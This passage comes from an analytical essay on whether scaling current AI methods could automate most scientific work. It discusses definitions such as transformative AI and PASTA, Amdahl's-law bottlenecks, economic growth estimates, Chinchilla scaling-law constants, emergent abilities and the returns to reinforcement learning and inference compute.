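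The last case is an AI built with the current recipe that discovers a better architecture. If the new design only trains more efficiently on the same data, it still counts as the current recipe. If it learns in a new way, the system that then does the science is no longer a product of current methods, although current methods led to it. The argument is that scaling could "yield" such systems, so this indirect route should count, provided that the AI supplied the idea. This route is demanding, though, because an AI built with the current recipe would first have to be good at one of the hardest kinds of research.

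### Altman's next transformer

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described something like this last case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, quotes a 2026 talk in which Altman bet that another architecture would be "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs" and said he would look for it with AI's help.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats Altman's remark as an admission. He points out that Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier to know how to build AGI, and that Altman did not say he had found the new architecture. Marcus lists Sutskever, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among other leading figures who no longer believe in pure scaling.

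The tone did change, but the quoted words don't support the word "need" in Marcus's title. Altman said that a better architecture probably exists and would be worth finding, which is compatible with believing that the transformer would get there eventually, at greater cost. His remark does count against the view that the transformer is the last important idea in AI, but neither Christiano nor Sutton ever claimed that no better architecture remained to be found.

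The implications of Altman's comparison depend on what the transformer contributed. Branwen thought that older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, would probably have worked as well, and that transformers mostly improved efficiency. If he is right, another gain of that size would make scaling more efficient without replacing it.

### How much came from better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithmic progress did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, instead put models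 and benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Its estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

When the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the effect is the same as having about 2.8 times as much compute each year. If developers also use four times as much compute each year, a round number for illustration, the combined effect is the same as multiplying compute by about 11 with the methods unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for a little over two-fifths of that growth.

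Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), give reasons to distrust any clean split between gains from better algorithms and gains from scale. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the period's main innovations in small models, they found less than a tenfold gain, and adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to under a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain depended on scale. A transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage grows as models get bigger. Allowing for this, they could explain a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

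A newer architecture can save proportionally more compute in a frontier model than in a small experiment. Suppose, as a simplification, that the loss falls as *C*⁻ᵃ for the older architecture and as *C*⁻ᵇ for the newer one, where *C* is compute, *b* is larger than *a*, and the two losses are equal at *C* = 1. To match the newer architecture at compute *C*, the older one needs *C* raised to the power *b*/*a*. If *b*/*a* is 1.1, the older architecture needs twice as much compute when *C* is 1,000 and ten times as much when *C* is 10 billion.

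Large savings weaken the rule that an invention counts as a current method if it only saves compute, because the difference between a more efficient method and a new capability is a matter of degree. An engineer can match a twofold saving by buying more chips, but nobody can match a 10,000-fold saving that way. An architecture that saves that much makes new things possible in practice, even if the old one could have done them in theory.

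The definition of current methods also affects what past trends can prove. AI improved over the past decade while researchers were adding both compute and ideas, so extending that trend into the future assumes that useful ideas will keep arriving. That assumption may be reasonable, but it means the forecast is not about compute alone. The claim that today's methods would be enough without further ideas needs narrower evidence, from experiments in which the method stayed fixed while the compute grew.

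### What the AAAI survey asked

The most widely quoted poll on scaling leaves open what counts as current methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth of all respondents were students. In the section on AGI, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

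That wording does not say which approaches are current or whether ordinary algorithmic progress counts as scaling them. News reports interpreted it differently. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the question to language models, although the article gave the broader wording. TechSpot described it as a question about adding computing power and data to current models, which is close to pretraining scaling. A respondent could have meant either, or could have been rejecting the current approach as a whole.

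In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. This adds to the ambiguity, because a respondent with this view might have said no to "current approaches" while expecting a language model with a proof checker to succeed.

The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). If only 31% answered the AGI questions too, the 76% would be about 112 out of 147 people. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more likely to choose that topic.

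Even so, a majority this large is decent evidence that, by early 2025, many academic researchers didn't expect scaling existing methods to produce AGI. It is weaker evidence about the methods used in late 2026, because reasoning models trained by RL were only months old when AAAI published the results. The respondents were also judging whether scaling would lead to AGI, not whether it could automate research. A system could do most of the work in chemistry or genetics and still fall short of AGI, so someone could have answered "very unlikely" and still accept that scaling might automate much of science.

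## What it would mean to automate most scientific work

AGI, the subject of the AAAI question, is a poor target for a claim about science, partly because people who use the term no longer agree on its meaning. Ajeya Cotra, who has studied the future of AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave an example to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. A moderator asked a panel of mostly investors and technologists whether AI that can do everything people can do was likely by 2030, and about seven in ten raised their hands. Yet eight in ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them, they replied that AGI more or less exists already.

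### Transformative AI and PASTA

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways. The first is that AI can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that then drives such a change. The second is that AI can do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is that AI is itself the technology that drives the change, for example as a new kind of surveillance or autonomous weapon.

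Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who read the short definition of the term underestimated how large a change it described, perhaps because they had heard so much talk of a "4th industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the original industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

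Cotra quantifies the definition. She told the interviewer Daniel Filan that transformative AI makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8% to about 32%. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her threshold as slightly lower, at roughly 20–30% a year. The measure is Cotra's own, and she notes that the draft report she was discussing with Filan, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

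Transformative AI is a slightly broader category than AGI. Cotra thinks a transformative system could surpass people at some tasks and fall short at others, and that a group of specialised programs might have the same effect as a single general one. For her forecast, she imagined a "virtual human", a program that can do anything a remote worker does, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought this would be enough to transform the economy, though perhaps a little more than was needed.

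Karnofsky later named the scientific part of the idea PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, either as one system or as a collection of systems. It does not have to be AGI, because it needs no skills outside research.

PASTA also differs from a tool that makes scientists faster. If a program halves the time a biologist spends on statistics, the biologist still has to do everything else, so the number of trained biologists still limits how much biology gets done. With PASTA, more computers would mean more research, including research into better and cheaper PASTA systems. Karnofsky's case for explosive progress depends on this feedback loop, which stays slow as long as any essential step requires a person.

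Automating *most* scientific work is a weaker target than PASTA. It is also easier to check than transformative AI, because it describes what the AI does rather than its effect on the economy. The same AI might or might not make the economy grow ten times faster, depending on the law and on how quickly people can build factories.

### Most tasks, most hours or most value

Suppose a laboratory's work consists of eight tasks, and AI takes over six of them: searching the literature, cleaning data, running statistics, drawing figures, drafting papers and formatting references. People still run the experiments, which is the seventh task, and choose the questions and interpret the results, which together are the eighth. Suppose also that the six automated tasks used to take 40 of every 100 working hours, experiments 45, and questions and interpretation 15. AI then does three-quarters of the tasks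 but only 40 percent of the work measured in hours.

A count of tasks is easy to manipulate, because anyone can split statistics into ten tasks or merge it with data cleaning. Hours are harder to manipulate, but counting them treats an hour of washing glassware as equal to an hour of planning next year's research. People care most about value, but it is the hardest of the three to observe. Wages are one substitute, and Karnofsky's test uses them. If the laboratory pays three times as much per hour for choosing questions and interpreting results as for its other work, the AI's six tasks account for only 31% of the wage bill. Even that may overstate the AI's share of the value, since a badly chosen question can make all 100 hours worthless.

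A program might also contribute most of a project's value while doing a single task and saving few hours of desk work, for example by picking out the one compound in a thousand that is worth making.

The tasks left to people tend to share features that make them hard to automate. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) name four such features in *Automating the practice of science*. A task's inputs may be scattered and unreliable, as when a researcher choosing a question draws on colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements. There may be too many options to search, as there often are when choosing an experiment. The task may need complicated hardware, or its goal may be partly a matter of taste, as it can be when choosing between two scientific models.

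Musslick and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that discovery in cognitive science may be too complex to compute even with unlimited data. This is weak evidence against automation, because the same limit would apply to human scientists, who make discoveries anyway. The hardware problem is more serious, because automating the work people do by hand requires expensive equipment.

### Three test cases

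Computers already do almost all scientific calculation. Musslick and colleagues recall that old statistics textbooks were full of shortcuts for working by hand. A statistician from 1930 might conclude that machines now do most of the work in the field, but nobody today would say so, because statisticians moved on to other tasks and "work" came to mean those instead. If tasks are dropped from the list once machines do them, people will by definition always do most of the work. The threshold therefore needs a list from a fixed date, as in Karnofsky's test, which refers to the jobs of 2016.

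A system could also do all the thinking but no laboratory work. Cotra describes something close to this, using the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's term "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which means AI that beats the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. Such a system would do nearly all the work in mathematics and theoretical physics. In the laboratory above, it would do seven of the eight tasks, which account for 55% of the hours and 65% of the work measured by wages, while people carried out its instructions at the bench.

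By all of these measures, that system has automated most of the laboratory's work, but it is not PASTA, because people still have to run the experiments that science needs. It could still be transformative. One of Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI only reads the literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, yet it speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Robots might eventually take over the bench work too, though Musslick and colleagues point out that laboratory equipment often costs millions of dollars and rarely suits more than one field.

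For the last case, suppose a system writes 1,000 papers a day and 100 of them are right, but nobody can check which. Knowledge would hardly grow, so this should not count as automating science. But checking a result doesn't require understanding it. A chemist can test the recipe for a new material by following it, without knowing how the system found it, and a proof checker can verify a proof that is too long for anyone to read.

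Whether an unexplained result is good enough depends on the field. Musslick and colleagues argue that prediction and control may be enough in engineering, whereas in basic science human understanding is part of the goal. They also describe a "paradox of automation", in which human supervisors become more important as an automated system becomes more efficient, as long as it still makes some errors. Checking results is therefore part of the scientific work, and a system that leaves it to people has automated only some of that work.

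A usable definition has to deal with all three cases. AI will have automated most scientific work when it can do the work that took up more than half of people's research hours in a fixed year, such as 2026, across most fields, at a similar cost and with results at least as reliable as theirs. Measuring work in hours is a convention, but it makes it possible to calculate how much faster research would go.

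### The bottleneck formula

Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can automate, and let *s* be the factor by which the AI speeds up that work. The automated part then takes *f*/*s* of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − *f*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In a 100-week project with *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, the automated part shrinks from 90 weeks to nine and the rest still takes ten, so the project takes 19 weeks, a speed-up of about 5.3. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would still take ten weeks, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10, however large *s* is.

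| Share automated (*f*) | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Automating just over half of the work would count as "most", but it would at best roughly double the speed of research. Once the AI is fast, automating more of the work helps far more than making the AI faster still. At *s* = 100, going from 90% to 99% raises the speed-up from 9 to 50. At 100%, no unautomated work remains to limit the speed-up, which equals *s*. The speed-up from PASTA therefore depends heavily on how close "essentially all" in its definition is to 100%.

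The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that the project stays the same, that the AI creates no extra work and that the remaining steps take as long as before. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. If the AI chooses experiments so well that the team needs only half as many, the remaining ten weeks become five, and the speed-up in the example rises from 5.3 to 7.1. If people instead have to spend five more weeks checking the AI's output, the speed-up falls from 5.3 to 4.2.

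People may also move to the tasks AI can't yet do. An institute might have 90 people who analyse data and ten who run experiments, with every project needing both. If AI takes over the analysis and the 90 analysts leave, the institute finishes no more projects than before, because the ten experimenters were already fully occupied. If all 90 retrain and there is enough equipment, 100 people run experiments and the institute finishes ten times as many projects.

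Extra people can even speed up a single project beyond the ceiling. If ten weeks of experiments can be split evenly among ten times as many people, they take one week, and a project that once took 100 weeks could take little more than one. But many steps can't be split up. For example, a two-year study of ageing in mice takes two years however many people work on it.

### How much would the economy change?

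AI could automate most research and change the economy only slightly or transform it. In his interview with Cotra, Wiblin says that thoughtful people who have studied the question hold views ranging from AI adding 0.3 percentage points to annual growth to peak growth of 1,000% a year or more. Growth of 1,000% would make the economy eleven times as large in twelve months. The two sides have explained their reasons to each other and still differ about a thousandfold.

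Cotra, who leans towards expecting faster change, thinks each side relies on a different period of history. People who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the leading economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television and computers all arrived in that time without visibly speeding up growth. Many economists conclude that new technologies sustain the 2% growth rate, and they expect AI to do the same.

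People who expect fast change point out that economic growth has become many times faster over the last 10,000 years. It was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. In their explanation, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. AI and robots that could do everything needed to make more AI and robots would restart that loop, without the delay of raising children.

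Each side also has an explanation for why the other is wrong. Those who predict slow growth point out that people have always expected the next invention to change everything, and that detailed stories about rapid change leave out the obstacles. Those who predict fast growth reply that their critics assume bottlenecks without showing that any particular one would hold growth to 2%, or even 10%.

The long historical record shows that growth rates can change, although people who expect slower change distrust the estimates for ancient economies. But the loop requires machines that do physical work as well as research. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the economic theory in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* and find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research and development (R&D) would speed up that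 change but might not cause it alone.

### An estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to estimate the effect from data. They start from an equation for the number of new ideas per year:

new ideas = B × K^β × L^γ × A^θ

Here *K* is research equipment, including computers, *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas and *B* is a constant. If β is 0.2, then 1% more equipment produces about 0.2% more new ideas. The number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, at a rate *n*, but a richer economy can keep buying more equipment. In the long run, the stock of ideas, and productivity with it, grows at the rate

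g = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

A larger β raises the top of the fraction and shrinks the bottom, so growth rises for both reasons.

To measure β for deep learning, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered data on 151 image-classification and object-detection models published between 2012 and 2021. They compared each model's performance with its training compute and with the quality of the research team, which they estimated from its members' publication records. For the two tasks together, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15–0.18% faster progress. Across all their estimates, a laboratory spending efficiently would put 29–44% of its budget into computing, whereas equipment gets less than 20% in most American science and engineering.

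They then asked what would happen if all American R&D came to depend on computing to this extent. Their equation gives about 2.1% with θ = 0.5, γ = 0.4, a β of 0.21 (which gives equipment 34% of the budget) and *n* = 1%, the value that reproduces their result:

1% × (0.21 + 0.4) / (1 − 0.21 − 0.5) ≈ 2.1%

Their preferred range is 2.1–2.4% a year, or 1.7 to 2 times the American average of 1.2% between 1948 and 2021. The result depends heavily on the task, since image classification alone implies 1.6–1.8% and object detection 3.1–3.9%.

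An extra percentage point of growth would be very valuable to any rich country, but it is far below Cotra's tenfold threshold. The estimate also treats deep learning as equipment for human researchers rather than a replacement for them. If equipment kept taking over more of the research until it did everything, growth in the same model would have no limit.

In the equation, compute can also substitute for researchers. Each doubling of compute produces 11–13% more new ideas, no matter how many doublings came before, whereas in the bottleneck formula extra speed eventually adds nothing. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fitted their data. But the data came from computer vision, where experiments are computations and labelled pictures are plentiful. They expect the result to hold in other fields because deep learning works in similar ways across fields, and because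 valuable research would attract investment in sensors, simulations and data. That seems reasonable for fields that simulations can describe well, but research that requires growing cells or building telescopes will probably behave more like the bottleneck formula.

### Experiments, regulation and factories

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments for and against tenfold growth, lists regulation and shortages of other inputs among the factors that could affect growth. Suppose, for example, that a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, and legally required trials take six of those years. If AI made the rest of the work instantaneous, the drug would still take six years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Better drugs might need shorter trials, but regulators would have to agree.

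New inventions also have to go into production. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes adjustment costs, the extra costs of quickly expanding computing and all other capital. Production limits the supply of AI itself too. Cotra points out that chips come from factories full of machines, which come from other factories, and so on back to raw materials. AI would have to automate this whole chain before machines could multiply without human labour. She thinks that AI with superhuman skill at computer work might do this within a year or two by directing people to build robots, but she is very unsure how hard it would be.

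Those who expect fast growth are right that a bottleneck can slow growth without holding it at 2%. But dismissing bottlenecks one at a time can mislead, because a single remaining slow step limits the speed of the whole process. Cotra suggests looking for early evidence by measuring how much AI actually speeds up people working in software and AI research. Those fields have few physical steps, so a small gain would count against explosive growth elsewhere. A large gain would be harder to interpret, because it wouldn't show how quickly laboratories and factories could follow.

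## How performance improves with scale

How much AI could speed up research depends on how capable it becomes. The argument's second premise is that deep learning improves regularly with scale. Most of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs that relate a model's loss or score to its size, training data or compute.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

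A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to know beforehand how good that model will be. Its engineers train dozens of small models by the same method, with different numbers of parameters and tokens, and record the final loss of each. They choose a formula with a few unknown constants and calculate the values that best match the recorded losses. Then they put the planned model's size into the formula to predict its loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends leaving some larger runs out of the fit and checking the formula against them, because a close match to the small runs doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

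The loss usually follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. If the exponent is −0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the starting point. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and engineers extrapolate by extending that line.

*Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to models trained on particle-physics data with at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then used it to predict the losses of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times that much compute. The actual losses differed from the predictions by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

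### Kaplan's laws and Chinchilla's correction

Kaplan and colleagues established how language models improve with scale. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, using up to 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5% when data was plentiful, and each doubling of the data cut it by about 6% when the model was large enough. Doubling the compute and splitting it optimally between model size and data cut the loss by 3–4%.

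This relation held as compute grew a hundred-million-fold. The shape of the network mattered much less. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of the curve, but they noted that it must flatten eventually, because their formula has the loss falling toward zero and nobody can predict every word of a text.

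"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also estimated how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. It recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Several companies followed this pattern and built very large models, most of which they trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The smallest models had too few parameters, and the largest used up the budget before processing enough text, so a size in between gave the lowest loss. Two other methods gave similar results. Model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so each should roughly triple when compute rises tenfold.

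Part of the disagreement came from the step size in gradient descent, which engineers shrink gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run. The loss partway through a run is higher than it would be if the schedule ended there, so they underestimated how effective training on less data was. Many of their models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in the trend that appears only in larger models.

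Chinchilla was trained to test the new advice. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data, with about the same compute budget. That budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine experimental budgets. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

### The formula and its constants

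Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, and *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other five symbols are constants:

| Constant | Meaning | Original value | Corrected value (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | loss that would remain with unlimited size and data | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
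| A | size of the penalty for having limited parameters | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | how quickly that penalty shrinks as N grows | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | size of the penalty for having limited data | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | how quickly that penalty shrinks as D grows | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The corrected values come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as they later confirmed.

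The correction supports Chinchilla's design. The original constants implied that a model of its size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the 20 used for Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on more tokens, because each answer then costs less. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

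For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658
≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.974

The same calculation for other models, with compute from the 6ND rule, gives:

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
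| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times both | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| A hundred times both | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove. It falls from 0.157 for Chinchilla to 0.069 for the model with ten times the parameters and tokens. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore removes about 56% of the reducible loss, but only 4.4% of the total loss. Another hundredfold increase would remove about 56% of what is left. Removing 90% of Chinchilla's reducible loss would take about 400,000 times its compute.

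These gains look tiny when expressed as probabilities. A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the right next token a geometric mean probability of 13.9%. The hundredfold increase raises this to 15.2%, and the limit is 16.2%. But the limit is uncertain. The standard error of *E* is 0.03, so the reducible loss remaining after the hundredfold increase could easily be 0.04 or 0.10 instead of 0.069.

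### Might the pattern end?

Gary Marcus has long argued that scaling laws are observed regularities, like the steady shrinking of transistors, rather than laws of nature, and may stop holding at any time. He is right that they are empirical, since no accepted theory determines the values of α and β. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly argues that a fitted power law summarises one range of conditions without identifying the mechanism behind it.

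Extrapolation also becomes riskier with distance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small error in the exponent causes a larger forecast error the further the planned run is from the test runs, and that a change in the data can alter the curve itself. The choice of formula also affects accuracy. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on large runs left out of the fit. On the most distant runs in one dataset, the two had similar errors when fitted to a full set of smaller runs, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the newer one's when they were fitted to a restricted set.

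But Kaplan and colleagues found that the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and a hundredfold increase would add only two more, so it would be surprising if the pattern broke down within that range. Marcus's objection is much stronger for a further millionfold increase, which would add six orders of magnitude, almost as many as those experiments covered.

The pattern also depends on having more data of the same kind. If Chinchilla's developers had kept the training data at 1.4 trillion tokens and added parameters without limit, their loss would never have fallen below 1.892 under the corrected formula, which is worse than the loss from increasing both parameters and data tenfold. If companies ran short of suitable text, the curve would flatten even though the law still held.

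### What a lower loss leaves open

The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and any particular ability affects only a small share of those tokens. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on knowing how a certain type of chemical reaction ends. If a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 10% to giving it 90%, it has learned a great deal about those reactions, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002. The hundredfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.088, which is enough to account for hundreds of such abilities, but the total doesn't show which ones the model has gained.

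This matters more if abilities appear suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised that idea in the 2022 paper "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models". They defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). On some tasks, models below a certain scale did no better than guessing, while larger ones did much better. The scaling laws for loss had not predicted these jumps.

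Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer, which is marked correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The score jumps even though the model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues replotted such results with continuous measures.

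Three years later, their explanation accounts for only some of the cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. One such change concerns in-context learning, the use of earlier text in the input to predict later text. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The benefit from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, in the same units as the loss.

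That jump happened during the training of individual models, whereas Wei and colleagues were comparing models of different scales. It shows that models can learn suddenly, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the next larger model will be able to do. The review also reports evidence that a model's performance on a hard task stays at chance until its pretraining loss drops below a threshold. This would be more useful to forecasters if they knew the threshold in advance. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) suggests that the original jumps may also have occurred because larger models are better at using the examples in a prompt, and because extra training in following instructions improves that ability in larger models.

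Schaeffer's explanation is only partly reassuring for people planning around AI in science, because all-or-nothing scores are the ones that matter for some scientific work. One wrong line invalidates a proof, and one wrong step in a laboratory procedure may ruin the experiment. In such work, a system can go from useless to useful quickly even though its accuracy on each step rises smoothly. Forecasters could anticipate this by measuring accuracy on the individual steps, but for most research tasks nobody has a good list of the steps.

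### Returns to reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss covers only part of the current recipe. Reinforcement learning usually has a score with a maximum, such as the share of problems solved, so a curve for it has to level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this formula, with some symbols renamed here to avoid confusion with the ones above:

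R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

*R(C)* is the share of test problems that the model solves after *C* units of RL compute. *R₀* is the share at the start, *R_max* is the ceiling, *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and *b* = 1, reaches 40% at *C_mid* and 56% with ten times that compute. Another tenfold increase adds less than four points, bringing it to 59.6%.

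Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. They fitted a curve to the test scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) and extended it to 100,000. The measured scores closely followed the extended curve.

The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. Model size mattered even more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake the 8-billion-parameter one. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one model, training method and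 set of problems, not to RL in general.

These forecasts extrapolate much less far than those for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues' main test extended the curve only twofold, compared with 113-fold in the particle-physics study. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares their curve with a simpler law that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the measured scores almost perfectly, and their predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could not determine the ceiling with the compute available, because its runs stopped well before the curve levelled off.

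Two scaling laws that agree over the measured range can differ enormously when extrapolated a thousandfold. The published evidence therefore shows that RL improves performance smoothly for a while, but not how much more improvement is possible. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and settings such as the step size follow power laws in compute, so engineers can at least plan their runs better than before.

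### What longer reasoning costs

RL also teaches a model to use longer reasoning well, so some of the gain from training appears only when the model runs with more inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) tried to separate this part of the gain from the rest in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. Using results for different lengths of reasoning, he estimated how well the newer model would do with only as many tokens as the older one used. He attributed any advantage at that length to RL and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

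| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longer reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens. A developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every question.

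In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared how much performance improves with RL compute and with inference compute. OpenAI had published two charts of scores for o1, its first reasoning model, on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was half as steep, so Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

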